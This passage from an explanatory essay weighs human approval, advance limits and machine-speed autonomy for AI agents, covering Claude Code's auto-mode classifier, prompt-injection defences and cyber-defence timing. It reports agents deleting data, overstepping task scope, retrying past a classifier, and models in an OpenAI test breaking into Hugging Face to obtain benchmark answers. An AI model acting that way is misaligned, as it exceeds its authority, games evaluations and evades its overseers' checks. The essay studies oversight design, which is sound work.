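A more practical objection is that the approver may get the blame without having had any control. Madeleine Elish calls this a moral crumple zone, which *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) describes as the nearest human operator absorbing responsibility for a failure despite having had little real control over it. Suppose the agent wakes the engineer with a message about an unusual transfer and offers two options, to disconnect the server or leave it running. The engineer can't see what else depends on the server, trusts the agent and chooses to disconnect it. Thousands of customers lose their bookings, the transfer turns out to be a backup, and the log shows that the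 engineer approved the shutdown.

*The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) concludes that responsibility should rest entirely with the people who configure an agent, and recommends strict liability so that a firm can't avoid liability by citing the agent's reasoning. It also argues that an agent makes up the explanation of its behaviour after the fact, and says investigators should rely on records that the surrounding software captures at the time. If that is right, an approver who has only the agent's explanation knows less than they think.

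Supporters of approval can accept most of this and ask for better approvals. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu argues that people must be able to work out what an agent did, under what authority and for what purpose, and must have a real chance to interrupt or refuse. The engineer would need to see the server's traffic directly, know what a shutdown would break, and have a few minutes to think. These requirements make the view much harder to follow. A company that cannot meet them would have to keep the agent away from the decision, because approval from someone who doesn't understand the request provides no protection.

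### Designing for more time

Supporters of approval also argue that the time budget can often be changed, because an engineer chose it, perhaps without noticing. If PocketOS's cloud provider had delayed the deletion by a day, the company would have had that day to object.

The same applies to the server at 3 a.m. The thief can take every customer record in twenty minutes because the server can send data that fast. With a permanent cap at a tenth of that speed, the theft would take 200 minutes. The engineer could wake up, wait out half an hour of sleep inertia, spend seventeen minutes on the response and still have two and a half hours left. However, every legitimate large transfer would also take ten times as long, which some companies could easily tolerate and others could not. Trading halts on stock exchanges similarly delay legitimate trades.

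The ICRC worries that military AI could speed up warfare and reduce human control. If one army automates to act faster, its opponent has less time to respond and a stronger reason to automate too. Both armies are then partly causing the shortage of time that they cite to justify automation.

This argument is strong when the danger is a mistake by the agent, because a company can decide how quickly its own agent's actions take effect. It is weaker when the danger comes from outsiders. A company can make theft slower, but it cannot control how fast an attacker works, and good design cannot slow an incoming missile.

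### Urgency as an excuse

Supporters of approval often suspect that people who say there is no time for checks just find them annoying. The six agencies describe a hypothetical company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction", and reviews those permissions only at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits all of the agent's access, and changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alarm. The company faced no emergency and had removed the checks for convenience.

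If an agent may skip approval whenever an alert looks urgent enough, anyone who can produce such an alert can also make the agent act. An attacker who wants to knock the customer database offline would only need to start a transfer that looks like theft, and the company's agent would shut the database down to stop it.

Mitchell and colleagues give an example of false urgency. In 1980, computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations and command posts prepared for war, until people compared different warning systems and discovered the error. The incident is a strong argument for a human check, but it is a single case that the researchers picked because it supports their position. A program that compared the same warning systems might also have found the error.

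This argument has the least evidence of the four. These examples show that people can misuse or misread urgency, but nobody has counted how often they do, and some emergencies, such as thefts, are real.

### When nobody answers

A rule that requires approval must also specify what happens when no approval arrives. The six agencies recommend a fail-safe default in which an uncertain agent stops and escalates to a person. This is sensible for a coding agent about to delete something, since not deleting it does little harm. But if an agent guarding a server stops, the thief carries on. The company therefore has to choose the least damaging default for each task, which for this server may well be restricting outgoing traffic.

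The company could also put a second engineer on call. In the earlier 3 a.m. example, waiting indefinitely for one engineer was worth 45 points, 15 less than letting the agent act at once. Suppose the agent calls two engineers who reply independently, and either can decide. The average wait for the first reply falls from ten minutes to five. Because the harm grows with the square of the wait, the average loss falls by three quarters, from 50 points to 12.5, and waiting is now worth 82.5. Letting the agent take back control after 14 minutes, now the best time to do so, would add less than one point.

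That is a surprisingly good result for the approval view, but it depends on the two engineers being equally competent and missing pages for unrelated reasons. If both rely on the same paging service to wake them and it breaks, having a second engineer doesn't help. A small company may also be unable to afford a second engineer.

A holding action, such as slowing down a server, is less disruptive than disconnecting it. The agencies tell organisations to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, so slowing down one server, which an engineer can undo in a minute, might not need approval. If the agent can do that and engineers usually reply within minutes, forbidding it to disconnect the server does almost no harm. But somebody must have authorised the slowdown in advance, which is a small form of bounded authority, so supporters of the two views would disagree mainly about how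 large such permissions should be.

If none of these measures is good enough, people who hold this view would keep agents out of the task. The company could leave the server to an ordinary program that blocks any transfer above a certain size. The program would also act without approval, but engineers could predict what it would do. Simple rules can still cause terrible harm. The ICRC classes landmines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and many states banned anti-personnel mines because of the harm they did.

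### The victims of waiting

The main objection to this view is that waiting is also a decision, and it can harm people too. If a thief copies customer records because nobody answered the phone, the company's rule has harmed those customers as surely as an agent's mistake would have, and the people who wrote the rule can't say they merely declined to act. In the earlier example, a rule that let the agent only slow the traffic led to a loss of about 61 points when replies took 30 minutes on average.

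Supporters can reply that this figure holds only if the company changes nothing else. Most of the loss came from relying on one sleeping person. With two engineers on call, both just as slow to reply, the same rule is worth about 68 points, compared with about 72 if the agent may also disconnect the server.

They can also point out that agents seem to err more often by asking too little than by asking too much. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate tasks to agents, counted 276 cases (4.2%) in which an agent took a consequential or hard-to-reverse step without asking, and 81 (1.2%) in which it asked for no good reason. In another 498 (7.5%), the agent acted outside the scope of the task. This evidence is suggestive at best, because people probably complain less about a needless question than about a deleted folder, and the counts don't measure the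 harm done or cover cases where a question went unanswered overnight.

A better reply is that the company knows what data is on the server and can estimate what a theft would cost, but knows much less about what an agent might do with powers that nobody has fully checked, as PocketOS discovered. If many companies use the same agent, it could also make the same mistake at all of them on the same night, while an engineer who sleeps through an alarm harms only one company. A cautious company might reasonably accept the loss from a theft rather than risk an unknown loss caused by an agent.

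None of these replies works for a ship with a missile coming towards it. Nobody can give the crew more time, a second approver would be too slow, and waiting may kill everyone on board. The ICRC's position allows for automatic defences in such cases, within limits and under supervision, and it is hard to see how anyone could reasonably refuse them. The objection succeeds for threats like this, but for an ordinary company protecting a server, it is mostly a good argument for putting a second engineer on call.

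### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires less than this view does. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context.

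Article 14 generally requires that a person be able to intervene, but not that they approve actions in advance. A human on the loop could satisfy it, provided that the person can actually stop the system. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This requirement does not apply to police, migration, border or asylum work where the law considers it disproportionate.

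Whether an agent falls under these rules depends on what it is for. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that guards a car-rental firm's database probably would not. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, putting a human in the process does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, which would otherwise have applied by 2 August 2027. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, in areas such as employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules. Systems on the market before the relevant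 date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that starts selling a high-risk hiring agent in November 2027 would therefore never have to provide a stop button under Article 14, as long as it makes no significant design changes and sells only to private firms.

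## The view that agents should act alone within limits set in advance

People who favour bounded authority argue that if no person can make a decision during an emergency, a person should make it beforehand. Nobody can approve each shot that a ship's gun fires at an incoming missile, for example, but somebody decided in advance what the gun may shoot at. In the same way, a company would decide in advance what its AI agent may do in an emergency, and the agent would be allowed to do only that.

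Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, makes this case for cybersecurity. Some defensive actions, such as cutting off a machine that is leaking data, must happen too quickly for the agent to consult a person. Ghanem thinks that approval for these would be only for show, and that organisations would end up no longer requiring it. Ghanem proposes that an accountable person instead write an action envelope that contains only actions the organisation can reverse within a time it can tolerate. The agent takes these without waiting for approval, and people audit them afterwards. Every other action needs approval first, and if it can't wait, the agent can't take it.

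Supporters of prior approval already accept small permissions, such as slowing down one server. Bounded authority extends these permissions and needs a method for deciding how far. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions have long delegated by approving rules instead of individual actions. For example, a shop manager may let cashiers refund up to £50 without checking each refund. An agent with such a rule acts alone within the limits, asks when it reaches them, and escalates or does nothing beyond them.

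There is some evidence that limits need not make an agent less useful. In a small experiment in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI* (2026), a limited agent completed 23 of 25 tasks. A version with more available actions, fewer checks and no pauses for confirmation completed 17 and made two unsafe changes. Twenty-five tasks are too few to show that limits generally help.

### An operating domain borrowed from self-driving cars

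Makers of self-driving cars state the conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, under which a car may drive itself. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) adapts the idea to agents that defend computer networks. Its version specifies which systems the agent may touch, when it may do so, how sensitive the data may be, and which responses the agent may use.

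In their worked example, a company lets its agent observe, raise alerts, slow down traffic and isolate single machines. The agent may isolate test machines without approval, but two people must approve isolating a system that customers use. It loses its power to act alone during maintenance and migrations, when normal activity can look like an attack. It may never revoke credentials across the organisation. If the agent finds strong signs of ransomware and a recent integrity check found no problems, the company's rules may temporarily expand its limits to let it isolate a production machine that is normally off limits.

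The agent is always in one of four states: giving advice, taking reversible actions, taking high-impact actions that somebody authorised in advance and will review afterwards, or halted. Staff need at least two independent ways to halt it.

Kang and colleagues concede that networks differ from roads. Damage can spread through many organisations' systems at once, the software depends on a long chain of suppliers, and attackers may target the logs and controls. They checked their framework only by working through two invented failures, and Ghanem reports no new experiment either. The support for this view is therefore largely argument, plus whatever companies learn from products that already work this way.

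### Drawing up the limits

The company starts by sorting the agent's possible actions by how easily someone can reverse them, how much they affect and how urgent they are. Ghanem considers reversibility the most important, because it "converts an error into a cost". *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from ExxonMobil, contrasts a coding agent that saves changes to a shared code store, where engineers can restore the old version, with an agent that sends commands to a chemical plant, where they can't undo the effects. Safin and Balta include the cost of undoing an action in their definition of reversibility, so an action that takes a week to undo shouldn't count as reversible when the harm arrives in an hour.

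Ghanem measures urgency by dividing the time available by the time a competent person needs to review the action. If the result is below one, there isn't enough time to review and approve the action, so the company must either authorise it in advance or bar the agent from taking it. Ghanem also asks whether an independent check can confirm that the action was right, and whether an attacker could manipulate the information it was based on.

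Next, somebody writes the envelope, which *AI-GRACE* (2026) says should list the permitted and prohibited actions and the accounts, data and tools they apply to. It should also state how long the permission lasts, how much the agent may use, when the agent must escalate and when it loses the permission. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) and the six cyber agencies both leave these decisions to accountable people, never to the agent.

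The company then has to enforce the limits outside the model. Summer Yue's instruction to wait for approval was in the model's working text, and disappeared when the software shortened that text. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a separate program that must approve every action. The program rewrites the agent's request in a standard form, so that a deletion counts as a deletion however the agent phrases it. It then checks the request against the company's policy and the state of the system, and permits, defers or denies it. The agent can act only if the program permits the request. Unlike a language model, the program is guaranteed to give the same answer to the same request under the same conditions.

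Credentials are another limit outside the model. If every token PocketOS's agent could reach had allowed only its current task and expired after an hour, the agent's misjudgement would have produced an error message. Caps on rate and spending work similarly. An agent that may refund up to £50 at a time and £500 a night can't lose more than £500 in refunds before morning, whatever it misunderstands.

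Some actions will be neither clearly safe nor clearly forbidden, so a person or an automatic reviewer has to decide whether to allow them. *Toward a Science of Intent* suggests requiring more confidence for more severe actions. A reviewer that is 80% sure the user wanted a file renamed might let the agent proceed, but 80% would be far too low for deleting a customer's account. If an action needs a person's approval, the company also decides whom the agent contacts, how long it waits and what it does if nobody answers. The waiting time can come from the earlier calculation of when to take back control.

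When an agent starts a subagent, the subagent should get only the authority its part of the job requires. A subagent that clears logs, for example, doesn't need access to the backups. *Accountable partial understanding* adds that the chain of authority must lead back to a person, and that the record must show what each agent was allowed to do and under what conditions, not just that one agent handed work to another.

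Finally, people review the limits and renew them or let them lapse. Ghanem lets only a person change an envelope and wants each widening recorded under that person's name. The company should also review the limits when it replaces the model, since its evidence about the old model may not apply to the new one. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, would also have software adjust the agent's authority continuously, below a ceiling that a person sets. If an agent has permission to trade because it did well in calm markets, a crash removes the reason for that permission. The software can then lower its trading limit, require approval, or let it only make recommendations until conditions recover.

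An approval can become outdated if an order passes every check and then sits in a queue while the market crashes and the agent's limit falls. Shajari addresses this by numbering each version of the agent's authority and checking the number again at the last moment. An order approved under version 41 fails once version 42 is in force, and the agent has to apply again. Shajari tested this only with a simulated broker.

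### Claude Code's auto mode

The best-documented gate of this kind is in Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026. In this mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's risky actions in place of the user.

Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. The first contains actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions the user has specifically allowed. The second contains edits to files inside the project folder, which users can inspect and reverse later. The agent takes actions in these first two tiers without review. The classifier reviews everything in the third tier, which contains all other actions, including running shell commands, sending requests to websites and starting subagents.

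The classifier begins with a fast filter, which gives a yes or no without reasoning and errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model considers it again, reasoning step by step. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic worried that an agent could persuade it to make a bad decision. It doesn't receive the contents of files and web pages either, since an attacker could have planted instructions there.

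When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode stops the agent and returns control to the user. Without such a limit, an agent could keep trying variations until one got through. If the classifier missed each dangerous attempt 17% of the time, independently, three attempts would have a 43% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.83³).

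Anthropic's March figures show what the second, slower check gains and loses:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real tool calls) | Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removed about 95% of the false positives but let through more than twice as many dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted the extra misses because there is little point in leaving an agent to work alone if it stops at one in twelve harmless steps. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

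How good these rates are depends on how often agents try something dangerous. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the gate would stop about eight of the ten dangerous ones and block 40 harmless ones. Five blocks in six would be false alarms, which is tolerable only because the agent can usually just retry once.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history, but the classifier sometimes treated the request as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no change that helped more than it hurt. The problem affects limits set in advance as much as the classifier, because users rarely say exactly what they are authorising.

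By autumn 2026, auto mode had become the normal way to use Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change in August for individual and team plans, after a study in which the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than 1,053 human testers did. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* now lists it as the starting mode for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. The gate itself also changed:

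- Some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, are now hard denials, which the classifier should never approve even if the user asks. A user who wants one has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.
- The classifier checks whether a code store is public before the agent sends anything there, and whether a command would destroy unsaved work.
- When a command needs the internet, the agent names the sites, and an approval opens those sites for that one command.
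- If Anthropic's server is supposed to review an action and returns no verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

The last of these is a sensible fail-safe default for coding. Another change is more questionable. In March, an unattended session would shut down when it reached the limit on blocked actions, because there was no user to return to. Now the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. That suits a company that wants its code finished by morning, but sessions nobody is watching no longer stop automatically at the limit.

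Organisations can write their own limits in plain language, naming the systems they trust and the ones they consider sensitive. However, Anthropic warns that an exception added by one developer can override some of the organisation's blocks. A limit that a user states only in conversation can also be lost when the software shortens the conversation, as Yue's was. For actions that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule that the software applies before the classifier runs.

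There is some evidence from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Outside researchers have since found failures in auto mode, and Anthropic has strengthened it in response. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which would include changes to a database like PocketOS's.

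### The server at 3 a.m. under limits

The company with the leaking server could draw up its limits like this:

| Action | Who decides | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Record the event, save evidence, wake the engineers | Agent | None |
| Cut the server's outgoing traffic to a tenth | Agent | This server only; the cut ends after four hours unless an engineer renews it |
| Disconnect the server | Engineer | The agent may do it after 35 minutes without a reply, if the company has tested automatic reconnection |
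| Lock one employee's account | Engineer | None |
| Lock every account, delete files, turn off logging, change these limits | Unavailable to the agent | None |

This roughly follows Ghanem, who would let an agent slow a connection by itself if the restriction expires automatically. Ghanem would also let it isolate a production machine if the company has tested automatic restoration. Otherwise a person must approve. The company in Kang and colleagues' example is stricter. Its agent would need two people's approval to isolate a server that customers use, unless the company's emergency rules applied.

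Slowing the traffic gives the engineer time to decide whether to disconnect the server. At full speed, the engineer has twenty minutes but needs 47, including half an hour to wake up properly. Ghanem's ratio is therefore about 0.4, and approval is impossible. If the agent slows the transfer at 3:01, the data that would have taken another nineteen minutes takes 190, and the ratio rises to 4. This means the company can let the agent slow traffic on its own without also giving it the much larger permission to disconnect the server.

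Letting the restriction expire automatically protects customers from a false alarm, but it also helps a real thief if nobody notices the theft. If the restriction ended after thirty minutes, the thief would be back at full speed by 3:31 with sixteen minutes' worth of records left, and would finish at 3:47. A four-hour restriction would outlast the slowed theft but not stop it, so the company also needs a rule for what happens at 3:36 if nobody has replied.

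### Counting how often people have to step in

If limits work well, people should have to approve fewer actions without more going wrong. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) propose two ways to measure how much an agent relies on human approval. The human-in-the-loop load is the total number of approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes. TCR@k is the share of all tasks that it completes with at most k approvals each.

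Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks. It completes 40 with no approvals, 15 with one and 5 with three, and fails the rest. Its load is 30 approvals, or half an approval per completed task. TCR@0 is 40%, TCR@1 is 55% and TCR@3 is 60%. An agent that fails every task requiring approval would look better than it is on load alone, because failed tasks don't count towards load, but they do lower TCR@k.

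Kolluri and colleagues used these measures to test defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read. Their software labels all data as trusted or untrusted, and anything the agent derives from untrusted data is untrusted too. The agent may take consequential actions alone as long as untrusted data hasn't influenced the decision. Otherwise it has to ask. With OpenAI's o3-mini model on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the results were:

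| Agent | Approvals needed on completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when the labels require it | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| Also keeps untrusted text hidden until needed (Fides) | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Also plans ahead to avoid having to ask (Prudentia) | About 17 | 59.1% |

The first two agents completed the same share of tasks overall, so the labels removed a third of the approvals without reducing the work completed. With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as Fides but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

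Prudentia saves some approvals by letting the agent ask once whether to trust, for example, an email that lists ten jobs, instead of asking about each job. This is much less annoying, but a user who wrongly trusts the email has approved ten bad actions at once. Fewer approvals can therefore mean that each remaining decision matters more. The measures also assume that people approve and refuse correctly. The labels protect only against attackers, so an agent that misunderstands a trusted request can delete the wrong folder without breaking any of these rules.

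Companies report simpler figures for their products. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the gate in the coding tool Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously blocked roughly 40% of actions. These figures show that agents interrupt people less, but they do not show how many dangerous actions got through.

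Kang and colleagues measure the probability that a qualified person could override the agent in time, which matters more in an emergency. A company can estimate this from its records of how fast staff respond to alerts. In the 3 a.m. example, if replies arrived at random after ten minutes on average, 86% would come within the twenty-minute budget. If the average were thirty minutes, 49% would. Their default test requires 95% of overrides to arrive in time, so this company would fail even with the ten-minute average. It would have to find a second engineer, slow the harm or bar the agent from taking the action.

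### Events that nobody foresaw

Critics say that surprises like the unannounced backup service will keep happening, because nobody can list in advance every situation an agent will meet. For example, in one of the failures Kang and colleagues invented, an agent notices that something is renaming huge numbers of files on an important server, assumes it is ransomware and cuts the server off. The renaming was part of a large migration that the company had approved but nobody had added to the agent's operating domain, and customers lose their service.

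The problem is worse when the agent faces an adversary, who can look for situations its designers left out and use them to surprise it. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that engineers can describe driving conditions reasonably well in advance, but that contested military environments are harder to describe.

One reply is that good limits restrict what the agent can do, and someone can work out the worst result of a permitted action without foreseeing the event that prompts it. If the agent slows a server's outgoing traffic for four hours, the worst likely result is a late backup and some annoyed customers, whether the traffic comes from a thief, a migration or something nobody has thought of. This reply works for actions whose harm stays small in all circumstances, but not for firing a weapon at a vehicle, where the harm depends on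 who is inside.

Another reply is to reduce the agent's authority when conditions are unfamiliar. After the failed migration, Kang and colleagues would limit the agent to giving advice when it lacks information about planned changes, and require two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything. Shajari's trading agent loses authority in a crash for the same reason. But this works only if the system detects that something has changed, and no sensor would have reported the new backup service. It also hands the decision back to a sleeping engineer in the confusing situations where a quick response may matter most.

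The objection narrows this view but does not refute it. A company can authorise an action in advance if it could accept the result even when the agent has completely misread the situation. Otherwise, it needs to have someone who knows the current facts make the decision, or prevent the agent from taking the action.

### Permitted steps that add up

An agent can also follow every rule and still do something that nobody would have allowed. If it may spend up to £100 at a time without approval and makes 50 purchases an hour, it can spend £40,000 in an eight-hour night. An agent that may read customer records and email suppliers can email those records to suppliers. A gate that checks actions one at a time would not prevent either outcome, because each action is within the rules.

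Limits can cover totals and combinations of actions as well as single actions. *AI-GRACE* requires the person who authorises an agent to consider simultaneous actions, the order of actions and the total exposure. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) formally defines a run as compliant only if, at every step, the action is on the permitted list and certain facts about the whole system remain true, such as "total spending tonight is below £500". That limit would stop the purchases after the fifth, even though the sixth looks just like the others. Kolluri and colleagues' software can handle the email because it also labels data by who may read it, and the customer records keep their label when the agent copies them into a message.

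Auto mode applies the same idea in a limited way. Its classifier treats commands that the agent joins together as one action, and when the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier evaluates what the program does. The classifier also receives the session's earlier tool calls, so it could detect a pattern across them, but it has no fixed limit on their total effect unless someone has written one.

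These replies work only for totals that somebody thought to limit. Each total also has to be counted across every agent involved, because five subagents with separate £500 limits can together spend £2,500.

Even a well-chosen limit on an agent's total actions can be wrong for a particular emergency. Suppose the company has ten servers and lets its agent disconnect any one that seems to be leaking data. If the new backup service starts on all ten at 3 a.m., the agent could mistake the backups for leaks and take the whole company offline within a minute, even though each disconnection is permitted. A rule that no more than one server may be disconnected at once would prevent this. But if thieves are copying data from all ten servers instead, the same rule leaves nine leaking until an engineer wakes up.

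## The view that agents must act at machine speed when people cannot keep up

Some people think that when harm comes faster than people can respond, the agent should do whatever it judges best. If it sees thieves copying data from all ten servers, they think leaving nine of them leaking until an engineer wakes up is the wrong way to be careful. They would let the agent disconnect all ten and have engineers check its work in the morning.

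This view goes further than bounded authority, whose supporters allow an action only if the company could accept its worst result. Supporters of machine speed would also allow actions whose worst result would be terrible, as long as waiting would probably be worse. Many people who call for "machine speed" want less autonomy than this once they name particular actions.

### The speed of attacks

The strongest case for this view comes from cyber defence. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first machine they enter to another. A defender who acts before then has only one machine to isolate. Criminal intruders took 29 minutes on average in 2025, 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. The fastest took 27 seconds. In one intrusion, the intruders began copying data within four minutes of getting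 in.

The engineer from the 3 a.m. example needs 17 minutes to respond on an ordinary afternoon and 47 at night. If the alarm sounds the moment an average intruder gets in, the engineer has 12 minutes to spare in the afternoon but at night is 18 minutes too late. No person can respond in 27 seconds, and many agents can't either. About half of Claude Code's turns last longer than 45 seconds, and an agent investigating an intrusion would have to read logs before acting. Against the fastest intruders, probably only a simple program with a preset rule would be quick enough.

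CrowdStrike sells automated defences, so it has a reason to stress these numbers. An intruder who has just broken out to a second machine may also not have stolen anything yet, so defenders often have longer than the breakout time to respond. The four-minute theft is better evidence for the advocates, though it is only one case.

Government agencies describe the same trend. Attackers now use agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let AI agents carry out stages of an attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in November 2026 that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports the NCSC's finding that these agents work faster than human attackers, search exhaustively, learn immediately from their failures and cost little to run. In minutes, they can find a forgotten key that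 might once have gone unnoticed for years. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports numerous such incidents at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure. CISA stresses that the agents use familiar techniques on familiar weaknesses, only faster and against more organisations.

The number of attacks matters as well as their speed. If three alarms arrive together and the engineer spends 17 minutes on each, the last response comes after 51 minutes.

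Slow decisions make this worse. Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, points out that an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can still take an hour (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*). An hour is about twice the average breakout time.

Some of that hour is probably spent finding someone with the authority to decide. CISA therefore tells organisations to designate people who can carry out "preapproved and tested containment actions" during an incident. *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that the FBI's 90-day Countershift campaign similarly urges companies to decide who can approve actions that may interrupt critical services. CISA gives this authority to people, so its advice would speed up the human response without removing it.

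### Which approvals the advocates would remove

Calls for machine-speed defence cover very different actions. Roy Katmor, who runs Orchid Security, says in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) that companies cannot counter autonomous attacks simply by hiring more people. Katmor wants the government to fund defensive automation and set standards for automated containment, which typically means isolating a machine or an account without waiting for a person. The security company Darktrace also wants autonomous containment, and reports that attackers exploited one vulnerable cloud system within 120 seconds of its deployment.

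*Autonomous AI Defense* (Aubley, 2026) goes further and argues for taking AI "off the leash" so that it can remedy threats at machine speed as well as detect them. Remedies can include deleting files and reinstalling systems, which are much harder to reverse than isolating a machine. TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses* proposes that agents find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers exploit them. These fixes are usually needed within hours or days, so a person could often review each one.

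NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes the most ambitious plan, a national programme to build agentic detection, analysis and response. According to Computer Weekly, the NCSC envisages "red" agents that look for weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against them, possibly without human intervention. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* gives the example of automatically blocking known malicious domains and networks across the country. This is a fairly modest step, because web browsers have automatically blocked known malicious sites for years. The main new danger is that one wrong entry in the blocklist could block a legitimate site for everybody at once.

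Most of these actions would fit inside an action envelope. The disagreement is about actions such as wiping a machine or shutting down a payment system, and advocates rarely say whether they would include those.

Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, gave Zurier an example where approval would be hard even with a person awake. An employee at a small water utility gets an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply. An advocate could argue that an agent with an accurate map of the plant's systems would do better than a tired employee without one, but a utility that can't afford night staff may not have an accurate map. Thomas would rather have the government fund shared round-the-clock monitoring and regional responders who understand industrial systems.

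### Why defenders can't simply copy attackers

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in *One does not simply defend agentically* (NCSC, September 2026) that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. Martin (2026) explains why in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. An attacker's agent can detect when it has succeeded, because the exploit works or the malware contacts its owner, but defensive work often has no such signal. A failed attack also does the attacker little harm, while a wrong defensive action damages the systems the defender is trying to protect. For example, a patch can take down the connection staff use to work remotely, and a firewall rule can break part of the business.

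Mistakes hurt a defender far more than an attacker. An attacking agent that fails 99 times in 100 still gets into 10 of every 1,000 companies it tries, while a defending agent that is right 99 times in 100 makes 10 mistakes in every 1,000 actions, each of which could cause an outage. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, so it doesn't oppose autonomous defence in principle. Chismon argues that nobody yet knows how to make autonomous defensive actions safe enough, and that organisations shouldn't rely on them in the meantime. They can begin with low-risk work, such as having AI summarise reports of new threats. The NCSC suggests judging anything more ambitious by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility.

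Chismon's argument is strong for everyday security work but weaker once an attack is under way. If ransomware is already encrypting a server, the server will soon stop working anyway, so the agent does little extra harm by disconnecting it. It is also clear enough whether some defensive actions have worked, since outgoing traffic either falls or it doesn't. But it is still hard to know whether the ransomware is real. In the scenario Kang and colleagues invented, the agent was confident that it was seeing ransomware when it was seeing a migration.

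Australia's advice is close to bounded authority. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* supports using AI to run response playbooks, sequences of steps people have written beforehand, at machine speed across several incidents at once. The directorate tells organisations to limit autonomous actions to those that are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible", and to require a person's approval for "high impact or state-changing actions". Read literally, the second rule would forbid most automatic containment, because isolating a machine changes its state. The directorate presumably means bigger changes, but organisations that follow the advice have to decide which changes are big enough to need approval.

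The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) returned to the subject in July, after an OpenAI test went wrong. OpenAI had asked a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, to complete a hacking benchmark. The models found a previously unknown flaw in software that OpenAI hosted, used it to help reach the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI researchers, to obtain the benchmark's solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards that normally restrict such behaviour. The directorate still thinks agents could become a "force multiplier" for defenders, but it advises organisations to keep human approval for high-impact actions, have a way to halt their agents, and widen an agent's autonomy only as evidence of its safety grows.

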